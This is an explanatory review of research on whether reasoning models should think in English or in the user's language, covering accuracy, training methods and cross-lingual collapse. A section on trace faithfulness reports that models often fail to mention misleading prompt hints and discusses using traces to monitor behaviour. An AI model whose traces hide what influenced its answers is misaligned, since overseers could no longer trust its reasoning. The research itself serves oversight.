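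Barua and colleagues tested the effect of trace length by comparing AIME with MMLU-ProX. R1-Distill-32B's English traces averaged 12,100 tokens on AIME and 3,100 on MMLU-ProX. On MMLU-ProX, in-language reasoning was competitive with English-pivot reasoning in the high- and mid-resource languages, and at 32 billion parameters it was better in Chinese and French. The two tests also differ in subject and format, so trace length may not be the only reason the results differ.

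Zhao and colleagues report scores on general-knowledge questions that fit the same explanation. They emphasise that forcing a model to reason in the question's language often lowers accuracy, as it did for most models in Yoruba. But over the fourteen languages other than English, forcing lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's average accuracy only from 63.3% to 62.5%, and it raised R1-Distill-Llama-70B's from 67.5% to 70.2%. Reasoning in the user's language may therefore not reduce accuracy on a short factual question in Spanish or Hindi, though it probably will on a hard mathematics problem.

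### Training data and the language of reasoning

Barua and colleagues next tested whether different pretraining would help. They fine-tuned three Qwen models of similar size on the same 20,000 English traces. Qwen2.5-7B was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the same model trained on more than a trillion further tokens of mathematics in English and Chinese. Qwen3-8B-Base was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. The table gives scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems easier than AIME.

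| Language and set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, English-pivot | 89.6 | 90.6 | 94.4 |
| French, in-language | 67.2 | 21.2 | 89.2 |
| Telugu, English-pivot | 74.2 | 80.8 | 90.2 |
| Telugu, in-language | 9.4 | 3.6 | 30.0 |
| Swahili, English-pivot | 50.4 | 45.0 | 71.4 |
| Swahili, in-language | 0.2 | 0.2 | 21.2 |
| Nine languages, English-pivot | 80.4 | 81.4 | 90.4 |
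| Nine languages, in-language | 32.3 | 12.6 | 62.6 |

Extra mathematics in pretraining slightly improved English-pivot reasoning but lowered the French in-language score by 46.0 points. Even the Chinese in-language score fell, by 36.4 points, although part of the added mathematics was in Chinese. Some of the drop comes from models switching out of the required language. When forced to reason in French on AIME, the mathematics model stayed in French in only 34% of its traces, compared with 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. The traces that switched to English were still much less accurate than the model's ordinary English-pivot traces.

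Qwen3-8B-Base did better in both set-ups. Barua and colleagues attribute this to its broader range of languages, but it also trained on twice as much text and more reasoning data, so the comparison can't show how much the languages contributed. The comparison between Qwen2.5 and its mathematics version is easier to interpret because the mathematics version continues Qwen2.5's training.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately for each language on 1,000 English traces that Gemini 2.0 Flash had translated into that language. For comparison, they fine-tuned one model on the same 1,000 traces in English and another on 20,000 different English traces. The table gives in-language scores on MMLU-ProX, where guessing would score about 10%.

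| Language | 1,000 English traces | 20,000 English traces | 1,000 translated traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 31.0 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Thai | 29.3 | 52.9 | 49.1 |
| Marathi | 14.6 | 31.5 | 40.0 |
| Telugu | 12.8 | 15.5 | 34.0 |
| Swahili | 8.2 | 13.9 | 26.5 |
| Average of eight languages | 24.3 | 43.8 | 45.5 |

Training on 1,000 translated traces worked about as well on average as training on twenty times as many English ones. The translated traces gave better results in the low-resource languages and somewhat worse results in French and Thai. With equal numbers of traces, the translated ones gave far better results in every language, so the advantage of English data in French comes from its quantity. Translated traces help partly because the model learns to stay in the target language. When the model was forced to reason in French on AIME, only about 70% of its traces passed the language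 check after training on 1,000 English traces, while all of them passed after training on translated ones.

Barua and colleagues also forced DeepSeek-R1 to write new traces directly in each language. Translated traces generally worked better, with the largest difference in Chinese. R1's own traces worked better on average only in Marathi. Neither kind closed the gap on long problems. On AIME, the models trained on translated traces averaged about 23% in-language, while the same base model, trained on the 20,000 English traces, reached 40.1% with English-pivot reasoning.

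Qi and colleagues had less success with a similar method. They trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill on 100 translated traces in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. When asked to reason in these languages, the model then almost always did so in Thai and Telugu, and about 80% of the time in Japanese, but its accuracy fell. Using 250 traces recovered little of the loss. However, R1-Distill was already a reasoning model, and before this training it had often ignored the instruction and reasoned in English or Chinese. The drop was therefore measured against accuracy that it had partly achieved in its stronger languages. Barua and colleagues compared in-language scores with each other, so their experiment shows how much training data can improve in-language reasoning, while Qi and colleagues' shows how much accuracy users lose by switching to it.

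### What goes wrong in a trace

To find out why in-language reasoning fails, Barua and colleagues collected wrong AIME answers from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, 100 for each language and set-up. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the answers into five error types by their most serious mistake, and native speakers of four languages checked samples. The table gives the shares of three types.

| Most serious mistake | English-pivot | In-language |
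|---|---|---|
| Faulty logical step | 47.6% | 34.4% |
| Wrong or misused concept | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Broken output, such as endless repetition | 0.7% | 11.3% |

The other two types, misunderstanding the problem and miscalculating, made up similar shares of the wrong answers in both set-ups. Logical mistakes made up a smaller share when the model reasoned in the user's language, but it also failed more often, on about 76% of attempts compared with 47% for English-pivot reasoning. If the samples are typical, faulty logic led to wrong answers on about 23% of all attempts with an English trace and 26% with an in-language one. With in-language reasoning, misused concepts also rose from about 10% to 19% of attempts, and broken output from almost nothing to about 9%.

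The types of error also differed by language. In Telugu, misused concepts made up 14% of the errors with an English trace and 28% with a Telugu one. A model that learned a theorem from English text may have trouble recalling or applying it in Telugu. In Latvian, about a third of the errors came from misunderstanding the problem with either trace language, so changing the language of the trace did not help the model understand the question.

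Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, that four habits were more common in English traces: setting intermediate goals, checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, and reasoning backwards from the goal. They used a small OpenAI model to count these habits in the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from Qwen, on school mathematics. The higher frequency in English might be why English traces are more accurate, but it could also be a side effect of learning to reason from English examples. The counts are approximate, since the OpenAI model agreed exactly with human annotators on between 67% and 87% of the Hindi and Malayalam traces, depending on the habit.

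### Errors from translating into English

Saji and colleagues compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language on MGSM and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions that they translated into Danish and five Indian languages. Models were generally more accurate when they reasoned in English. The gap was wider in low-resource languages and wider on GPQA than on MGSM, but it was small on the Danish version of GPQA.

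But reasoning in English can also introduce errors. In one Hindi problem, Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. Each of the others sends him two five-page letters a week, and he does the same in return. He takes six minutes to write a page. When QwQ-32B reasoned in Hindi, it correctly calculated that he writes 30 pages a week to three people, which takes three hours. When it reasoned in English, it misread the Hindi as saying that Mike sends two letters a week altogether and answered two hours.

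To count such cases, the researchers used the same OpenAI model to check whether each wrong English trace had left out or mistranslated part of the question. The model attributed 77% of the wrong MGSM answers in the low-resource languages to translation, compared with 30% in the high-resource ones. On GPQA, the figure ranged from 33% to 44%. People who checked 150 of the judgements agreed with 77% of them.

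Saji and colleagues conclude that reasoning in the question's language would probably have avoided these errors. The pen-pal problem is an example, but the count doesn't establish this in general, because the judge checked only whether the English trace contained a mistranslation. A model that misreads a Swahili sentence may misread it whichever language it reasons in. Most of these errors are probably the same understanding failures that Kang and colleagues measured. If reasoning in the question's language avoided most of them without adding others, it would have been more accurate than reasoning in English for low-resource languages, but it was less accurate.

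### Whether the trace reflects the model's reasoning

A trace is useful for checking an answer only if the model relied on the trace to reach it. Researchers call such a trace faithful, and they test for faithfulness by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have reached the answer in some other way.

Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of reasoning traces for MGSM problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then gave the wrong number as its answer in 12% of English cases and in 40% to 61% of cases in the ten other languages. They interpret this as stronger reliance on the trace outside English. However, a model that uses the earlier steps to correct the number is also relying on its trace. Qwen3 models seldom repeated the wrong number in any language, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had been trained on the problems.

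Another experiment swapped traces between languages. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered 87% of the Telugu questions correctly when given the traces it had written for the Chinese versions. When it was given Telugu traces for Chinese questions, its accuracy fell to about 40%. With a good trace, the model no longer needed to understand the Telugu question well.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, looked at why reliance differs between languages. They had four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answer the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, replaced one word in each trace with its opposite, and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell:

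drop = log *p*(answer | question, original trace) − log *p*(answer | question, altered trace)

On questions that mainly test knowledge, the drop was larger in languages with less training text. The altered word noticeably affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. On questions in mathematics and logic, the amount of training text made little difference. Resck and colleagues explain that a model that can recall a fact in English can ignore a mistake in its reasoning, but if it can't recall the fact in Yoruba, it must rely on that reasoning. In mathematics, the model has to work out the answer in every language.

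Resck and colleagues suggest that reading a model's traces to monitor its behaviour may be most informative in low-resource languages. Their evidence comes from only eight languages and from small models that produced a usable answer 35% of the time in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English. Even when a model relies on its trace, the trace may not mention everything that influenced the answer. Resck and colleagues cite another study in which models in many languages almost never mentioned misleading hints that researchers had put in the prompt.

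### The case against reasoning in English by default

English-pivot reasoning usually gives the most accurate answers to hard problems, but a user who doesn't read English can't check the steps. A Hindi speaker who sees only "two hours" can't tell that the model misread how many letters Mike sends. Qi and colleagues argue that people can oversee a model only if they understand its trace, but they did not test with users whether traces in the user's language increase trust or help people catch mistakes. A faithful translation of the English trace would also have exposed the error about the letters, though it would use more tokens and could introduce translation errors.

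A model may explain the same answer differently when asked in another language. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the visible steps of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on the same questions in seven languages in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*. They used only pairs of correct answers and scored how closely the steps matched, from 0 for unrelated sentences to 1 for a direct translation. The averages were between 0.50 and 0.63, and the steps often came in a different order. Two English explanations of a reworded question matched more closely, so changing the language adds to the ordinary variation between replies. A different explanation can be equally valid, but a teacher who checks a model's English explanations can't assume that pupils who ask in Arabic will get the same ones.

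Reasoning in English can also lose distinctions that matter for the answer, especially when the question is about local customs or depends on its phrasing. The evidence that reasoning in the question's language preserves them is mixed. The earlier experiments on recall found that many models answer cultural questions better in the local language than their general ability in it would predict. But when Yong and colleagues forced s1 to reason in the question's language, the gains on culture-specific questions were small and inconsistent. s1's training traces covered science and mathematics, so it had not been trained to reason about culture in any language.

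Mixing languages is a possible compromise. After s1 finished its English trace, Yong and colleagues added "Wait" in the user's language so that the model continued reasoning in that language. Average accuracy on MGSM rose from 87.4% to 87.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model and fell from 74.8% to 74.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, differences that could be due to chance. The best single language for the trace also varied. For Japanese questions, the 14-billion-parameter model did best with French or Thai traces, both at 85.6%, compared with 83.6% in English. That difference is only five problems out of 250, and chance usually inflates the best of eleven results.

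The evidence is better for choosing the language to suit the question. Diskind and colleagues' models recalled many more facts when they first considered where a fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. *ExpLang* (2026) applies a similar idea to training, letting the model choose its thinking language during reinforcement learning so that it can explore more ways of solving a problem.

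## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning carry across languages

Fine-tuning on translated reasoning traces teaches a model by imitation, so a developer who wants a model to reason in Telugu needs Telugu traces. Reinforcement learning needs only Telugu questions and a program that can check the answers.

### Imitating a trace and rewarding an answer

Fine-tuning corrects the model at every token, as pretraining does, so with a German solution most of the correction goes into writing German in the style of the example and little into the arithmetic. Reinforcement learning scores each attempt as a whole. The studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several attempts at each question, often 8 or 16, and training compares them with each other:

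advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Swahili problem about Asha's oranges and two of them reach 15. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the other six less probable. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, so the questions must not be too hard for the model in the training language.

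Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own correct attempts, so it strengthens ways of solving problems that the model already has, including those it learned from English text. Fine-tuning on someone else's German solutions may replace those methods with less familiar ones. This is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to transfer better across languages.

### How the two compare

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small model without post-training. They translated GSM8K, the set of English school math problems that MGSM is based on, and trained copies of the model, each on about 8,000 problems in a single language. They trained some copies to imitate the worked solutions and others with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of MGSM problems that each model solved.

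| Training language | Fine-tuning, average of ten languages | Reinforcement learning, average of ten languages | Reinforcement learning, English | Reinforcement learning, Bengali | Reinforcement learning, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 31.8 | 63.4 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| English | 45.2 | 62.7 | 85.8 | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Chinese | 46.9 | 66.0 | 86.1 | 48.3 | 10.3 |
| Japanese | 47.6 | 70.9 | 88.1 | 61.7 | 14.1 |
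| German | 46.3 | 71.5 | 91.0 | 63.3 | 15.9 |

Reinforcement learning outperformed fine-tuning by 17.5 to 25.2 points, depending on the training language. Training on German gave an average 8.8 points higher than training on English, although Qwen had been pretrained on far more English. Performance in Swahili improved little with any training language, probably because the model could barely process the questions.

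Part of the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes from the fine-tuning examples. GSM8K's solutions are only a few lines long, and fine-tuning on the English ones raised the English score from 63.4% to just 64.7%. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned on correct solutions sampled from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. With German data, the average was 66.8%, compared with 46.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 71.5% for reinforcement learning. The better examples closed about four fifths of the gap.

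The results on harder mathematics are less uniform. For the tests on translated MATH-500 problems, Huang and colleagues trained on a larger set of about 45,000 problems with longer solutions. With English training data, reinforcement learning averaged 55.7% across six languages, compared with 46.8% for fine-tuning. The whole difference came from Chinese and Japanese, and the fine-tuned model did slightly better in German, French and Spanish.

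The advantage of non-English data also shrank in a larger model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, reinforcement learning on English, Chinese and German problems gave MGSM averages of 75.0%, 75.2% and 77.0%. Huang and colleagues describe this as consistent with the smaller model's results, but a lead of two points is much weaker evidence than the smaller model's lead of 8.8. Fine-tuning showed no such advantage, and on MATH-500 German examples gave a lower average than English ones (30.6% against 46.8%).

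### Why German questions worked better than English ones

The best-supported explanation comes from Huang and colleagues, who checked which language the models wrote in. After reinforcement learning on English problems, the model answered 96.2% of German questions in German. After reinforcement learning on German problems, it answered none of them in German and wrote mostly in English or a mixture of the two. Training on German questions gives a model the chance to solve them in English, and the reward strengthens that habit, which cannot happen when the model trains only on English questions.

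Adding a prompt and a reward for answering in the language of the question lowered the German-trained model's average on MATH-500 from 61.4% to 52.0%, below the English-trained model's 55.7%. With the prompt alone, the German-trained model still answered no German questions in German, and its average barely changed. This is good evidence that switching languages produced its advantage on non-English questions. Switching does not explain why it also did better on English MGSM problems (91.0% against 85.8%), where neither model needed to switch.

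Another explanation is that German gives the model more varied attempts to learn from. When the untrained model answered each question six times, its answers had an average similarity of 0.62 in English and 0.43 in German, on a scale from 0 to 1. In published figures for six languages, the model generally did better after training on languages in which its answers were more varied, with only Spanish and Chinese out of order. But six languages is a small sample, and variety may matter mainly because some of the varied attempts are in English.

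Huang and colleagues also suggest that training on German disturbs the model's internal representations less. Training moved the hidden states in the last layer by an average of 41.2 for the German-trained model and 41.3 for the English-trained one, a difference too small to be good evidence for the claim. They also measured the distance between the centres of the hidden states before and after training. This distance was smaller for the German-trained model with the language reward than for the English-trained model, but the German-trained model scored lower.

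### Accuracy rises as the trace turns English

Reasoning in the language that dominated pretraining helped the German-trained model, but it is a problem for users who want to read the reasoning in their own language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes cross-lingual collapse, in which the trace reverts to the dominant language while accuracy keeps rising. The study trained three small models with GRPO on GSM8K problems translated into five languages, rewarding only correct answers. The table shows accuracy on the translated test problems and the share of words in the trace that were in the question's language.

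| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share in the language before | Share in the language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 58.3 | 74.6 | 94.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Thai | 36.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 8.3 |
| OLMo2-1B, Korean | 6.6 | 46.5 | 93.7 | 14.3 |

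Llama's traces switched from Ukrainian to English between steps 100 and 250 of training, and its accuracy jumped at the same time. This can happen because the advantage formula compares each attempt's reward with the mean. Suppose a model writes 10% of its attempts in English and the rest in Ukrainian, and 70% of the English attempts are correct but only 40% of the Ukrainian ones. The mean reward is 0.43, so an English attempt is on average 0.27 above the mean and a Ukrainian one 0.03 below it. Training therefore makes English more common, and soon nearly all attempts are in English.

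Accuracy and the language of the trace therefore change for the same reason. The model can still read Ukrainian, and it combines this with a stronger ability to reason in English. If a test scores only answers, this counts as successful transfer to Ukrainian, even though the model may have become no better at reasoning in Ukrainian. The same process seems to explain Huang and colleagues' German result.

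*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) relates the drift to how much text a language has, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama switched away from Ukrainian but not Thai, while Qwen switched away from Thai but not Ukrainian. Llama's Thai accuracy rose by 16.3 points while its traces stayed mostly in Thai, so a large gain doesn't require a switch. OLMo2, which its developers trained almost entirely on English, switched away from all five languages.

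Training on harder problems made the model more likely to switch to English. After 2,000 steps on school problems, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When harder problems were mixed in, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on the Korean version of MATH-500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning outside English lowers accuracy slightly on school problems and much more on competition problems, so a model gains more by switching to English when its training problems are harder. On Korean general-knowledge questions, the model trained on the mix also wrote mostly in English, but it scored only 1.9 points higher than the one trained on school problems alone. Neither model scored far above chance, so switching may not have helped there.

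### What it costs to keep the language

Adding a reward for Ukrainian words prevented nearly all of Llama's collapse into English, but its accuracy rose less. Lowering the sampling temperature also helps prevent the collapse, because it makes the model's attempts less random, so the model seldom tries English. At a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1.0, 81.2% of the words stayed Ukrainian. Accuracy on school problems reached 65.6% instead of 70.9%, so the model kept about two thirds of the gain it made at 1.0. On MATH-500, it gained 1.8 points instead of 12.0.

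A much larger study found a smaller disadvantage to reasoning in the language of the question. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and other puzzles that a program generates in many languages. They trained each model separately in eleven languages, rewarding it either for reasoning in English or for reasoning in the language of the question. Both rewards worked, and the models reasoned in the intended language more than 90% of the time in languages they had trained on. On average, the models that reasoned in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and it was 6.6 points when the training mixed all eleven languages.

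Reward design may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the right language, so a wrong answer in German could score as high as a correct one in English. Dobler and colleagues gave the language reward only when the answer was correct, and it was worth half as much. They also left out model-language combinations in which fewer than 2.5% of the original traces used the language, because a reward can't strengthen something the model never does. Their averages therefore exclude many of the cases where reasoning in the user's language would have been hardest.

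Dobler and colleagues also qualify the claim that non-English data is better. On new puzzles of the kinds the models had trained on, training in the test language usually worked best. English training raised scores by 25.9 points in English and 17.3 in Swahili, while Swahili training raised them by 20.4 in English and 32.2 in Swahili. English was often not the best training language for improving scores in other languages, but most training languages gave similar results.

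Training made Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason during its developers' post-training, worse at hard mathematics. Its score on the harder levels of PolyMath fell from about 39% to 25%, averaged over eleven training runs, each tested in its training language. Training on English questions mostly avoided this loss. Training the same model family on Swahili or Telugu also sharply lowered its scores on puzzles with English content. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no earlier post-training, gained 17.2 points on the same PolyMath problems. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not penalize moving away from the original model, though such a penalty might have limited the damage.

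### From one training language to eight

In *Parallel Scaling Law*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training a model on the same problems in several languages. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had ordinary post-training, on 1,000 English mathematics problems. They then added translations in Russian, French, Spanish, German, Bengali, Thai and Chinese, one language at a time. Ten percent of the reward was for using the right language, and over 99% of the traces did so. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in eleven languages, including three that were not in the training data (Swahili, Telugu and Japanese).

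| Training languages | Average | English | Swahili | Telugu | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 74.8 | 18.0 | 26.6 | |
| English | 54.2 | 79.2 | 19.4 | 27.4 | 1.16 |
| English and Russian | 57.9 | 78.4 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 2.50 |
| Four languages | 58.4 | 77.8 | 24.0 | 34.2 | 3.00 |
| All eight | 59.5 | 76.6 | 33.8 | 38.2 | 3.63 |

(The paper's table has the Swahili and Chinese scores in each other's columns in most rows. The relative gains it lists separately show which is which.)

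The transfer score compares improvement in the languages outside the training data with improvement in those inside it:

relative gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before

transfer score = average relative gain in unseen languages / average relative gain in training languages

Adding Russian raised the average by 3.6 points, and the six other languages together added only 1.7 more. Yang and colleagues call this the first-parallel leap. They fitted a power law to the results for two to eight languages, where *X* is the number of training languages, including English:

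transfer score = 2.00 · *X*^0.29

accuracy = 56.98 · *X*^0.02

For eight languages, the formulas predict a transfer score of 3.66 and an accuracy of 59.4%, close to the measured values. For English alone, they predict 2.00 and 57.0%, but the measured values were 1.16 and 54.2%. Yang and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that models trained only in English learn patterns specific to English.

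The law for the transfer score is less reliable than it looks, because the group of unseen languages shrinks as training languages are added. It contains nine languages when there are two training languages, but only Swahili, Telugu and Japanese when there are eight. Swahili starts at 18.0%, so a rise of a few points is a large relative gain, and Swahili counts for more as the group gets smaller. Calculated for the same three languages throughout, the score still jumps from 1.3 to 3.9 when Russian is added, but it then varies between 3.4 and 4.2 without growing steadily, and ends at 3.6.

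Average accuracy in the three unseen languages rose from 35.1% after English training to 40.7% after adding Russian and 45.1% with all eight languages, while the English score fell 2.6 points from its peak. When Yang and colleagues replaced the Russian translations with 1,000 different Russian problems, the results were worse, so repeating the same problems in both languages seems to help. The reason is unclear, because GRPO scores each version separately and gives the model no sign that two questions are the same.

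### How much of the gain is the answer format

A model can also score higher after training because it has learned the test's answer format. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 Belebele reading questions in six Arabic dialects. The models learned to reply with only the number of the correct option. If Arabic training taught them something about related languages, it should have helped most in Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are also Semitic, and less in Japanese, Korean and French.

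GPT-OSS-120B's average over these six languages rose from 45.3% to 78.8%, but French gained 33 points and Korean 32, while Amharic gained 22 and Hebrew 44. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on average, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which started at 88.2%, gained 2.3 points. Haj Ahmed and colleagues fitted the gains in all 42 combinations of model and language with a linear formula:

gain = constant − 0.45 · accuracy before

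Languages with lower starting scores tended to gain more, and the starting score alone explained nearly half of the variation in gains. Adding a term for Semitic languages showed that they gained 8.2 points *less* than other languages with the same starting score. Sharing a type of script with Arabic, as Hebrew does, made no clear difference.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-120B gained 41.0 points when it could reason before answering, and GPT-OSS-20B gained 22.8. Fine-tuning had produced gains of 33.5 and 22.0. Reasoning doesn't change a model's parameters, so these models could already understand most of the passages and had failed because they had to answer immediately. The study can't rule out transfer between related languages in general. It has only 100 test questions per language, and nearly all of the large gains come from two models. The instructions were in Arabic for every test language,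 so some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning to follow them.

The same explanation fits part of the comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in published models. Yang and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters generally got worse in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu after fine-tuning, while those trained by reinforcement learning improved. But the models trained by reinforcement learning all started from models without ordinary post-training, which solved fewer than 5% of the MATH-500 problems in Swahili and Telugu, though up to 31.4% in Bengali. The fine-tuned models that got worse started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. The one fine-tuned model of this size that improved, an R1-Distill model, also started from a model without post-training. In Telugu, reinforcement learning raised one model's MATH-500 score from 4.4%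 to 25.8%, about where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started (26.6%).

Yang and colleagues also found a larger gain for the base model when they trained base and instruction-tuned models on the same English problems. GRPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 26.6% to 52.2%, but that of the Instruct version only from 50.9% to 54.2%. Most of the base model's gain therefore brought it to the level the Instruct version had already reached through ordinary post-training.

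Huang and colleagues also started from a model without post-training. On a shortened version of MMLU-ProX, with ten options per question, it scored 5.0%, half of what guessing would give, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. After reinforcement learning, the models scored 26% to 27% on the paper's translated science questions from GPQA, which have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Huang and colleagues nevertheless count this as transfer to scientific reasoning.

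Format does not explain all of the gains in mathematics, though. When Huang and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt to show the answer format, the model without reinforcement learning still averaged 46.2% over seven languages on MGSM. The model trained on German by reinforcement learning averaged 80.1%. Format also cannot explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already answer in the expected format, rose from 18.0% to 33.8% in Swahili after training on eight other languages.

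## Training models to reason in the user's language

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers often shifts a model's reasoning traces into English, so developers who want traces that a Swahili or Telugu speaker can read have to train for them. Mofakhami and colleagues did this with Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere Labs released in September 2026. "L2" is their term for the language of the user's prompt. They know of no other open model trained to reason in as many languages.

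### One mixture of three kinds of data

They further trained Tiny Aya, a base model that supports more than 70 languages, on long texts so it could handle 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000. They then fine-tuned it on a mix of three kinds of examples.

| Data | Examples | Languages | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | about 2.2 million | English | in English |
| Translated reasoning | about 286,000 | 44 others | in the same language |
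| Ordinary instructions | about 4.9 million | 67 | empty |

The English data is the main source of problem-solving ability. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B generated about 1.7 million of the English reasoning traces. Cohere's translation model and DeepSeek-V3 then translated a small part of the English data. Arabic, French, German, Japanese and Korean have between 21,000 and 25,500 translated examples each, and together they make up 40% of the translated data. The other 39 languages have between 2,900 and 5,800 each.

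Mofakhami and colleagues applied most of their filters to the English originals. They kept only examples whose question, trace and answer a classifier recognised as English, and discarded texts that mixed languages. They also discarded traces that discussed translation or named a target language, because a request to translate something into French makes no sense when the request itself is in French. No person assessed the quality or fluency of the model's traces afterwards.

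Each batch, the group of examples a model processes before its parameters are adjusted, contained all three kinds of data in fixed proportions, so the model learned to solve problems, reason in other languages and follow ordinary instructions at the same time. The ordinary examples were marked as ones to answer directly. They kept the model from losing its ability in languages that had no reasoning data and gave it practice in answering a Welsh question in Welsh.

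### Scoring the answer and the trace

A model trained to reason in the user's language has to answer correctly and write its reasoning trace in that language. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore report both accuracy and the in-language rate, which is the percentage of traces that a language classifier labels as mostly in the language of the question. They also combine the two into a single score to compare models.

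Results on the Hindi version of MGSM show why both accuracy and reasoning language need to be measured. M-Thinker-7B, a research model trained on mathematics in five languages, wrote all its traces in Hindi but solved only 1.2% of the problems, a score so low that some answers may have been in the wrong format. Magistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral, solved 82.8% but wrote no traces in Hindi. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker solved 74.0% and always reasoned in Hindi.

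Two separate averages still don't show how often a model does both at once, because an answer counts as correct even if the trace was in English. The share of replies that succeed on both counts can be as low as

accuracy + in-language rate − 100

and as high as the smaller of the two. In Swahili, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker solved 80.8% of the MGSM problems and wrote 80.7% of its traces in Swahili, so between 61.5% and 80.7% of its replies were correct and reasoned in Swahili. Barua and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by counting an answer only if it met both conditions.

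A third measure detects traces that get stuck in a loop. It counts how often each sequence of four tokens, *g*, occurs in a trace:

repetition = Σ (count of *g* − 1) / Σ (count of *g*)

The sum in the numerator covers only sequences that occur more than once. If a trace contains 100 sequences, and one occurs 41 times while the rest occur once each, the score is 40/100 = 0.4. Looping matters because a model that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens never gives an answer.

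All the models received the instruction "Think in the same language as the prompt" before each question. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker's training data included this instruction, and without it the model may go back to reasoning in English. Its in-language rates therefore apply when the user or the application adds the instruction.

### What reasoning in the user's language costs

To isolate the effect of the trace language, Mofakhami and colleagues trained a second model, Tiny Aya En-Thinker, on the same data with every trace in English. They also used language forcing to make Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size, reason in the user's language. The table gives averages over all languages except English. For each model, the first figure is accuracy and the second, if any, is the in-language rate.

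| Test | Tiny Aya, English traces | Tiny Aya L2-Thinker | Qwen3.5-4B, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 70.8 | 68.0 / 96.5 | 50.6 / 94.3 |
| PolyMath (harder mathematics) | 18.6 | 11.1 / 94.9 | 27.6 / 87.6 |
| MIST-OEG (open-ended writing) | 85.3 | 85.8 / 95.2 | 67.7 / 93.3 |
| Marco-Bench-MIF (following instructions) | 52.8 | 50.7 / 96.8 | 33.8 / 82.3 |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday common sense) | 72.3 | 70.7 / 98.3 | 77.0 / 94.7 |
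| Macaron-MCQ (cultural questions) | 42.6 | 39.8 / 93.8 | 37.7 / 91.1 |

Tiny Aya L2-Thinker reasoned in the user's language in more than 93% of cases on each of six tests, which together covered 60 languages. On five of the tests, its average score was within three points of its English-reasoning counterpart's, but the differences were larger in some languages. In French, accuracy on MGSM fell from 84.4% to 73.6%, although French had about 24,000 translated traces.

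PolyMath is the exception. Its score gives more weight to harder problems:

score = (2 · medium + 4 · high + 8 · top) / 14

On the medium level, average accuracy outside English fell from 51% with English traces to 37% with traces in the user's language. It fell from 27% to 15% on the high level and from 6% to 3% on the top level. The model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on medium problems and about half on the hardest. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning outside English lowers accuracy slightly on school problems and much more on competition problems.

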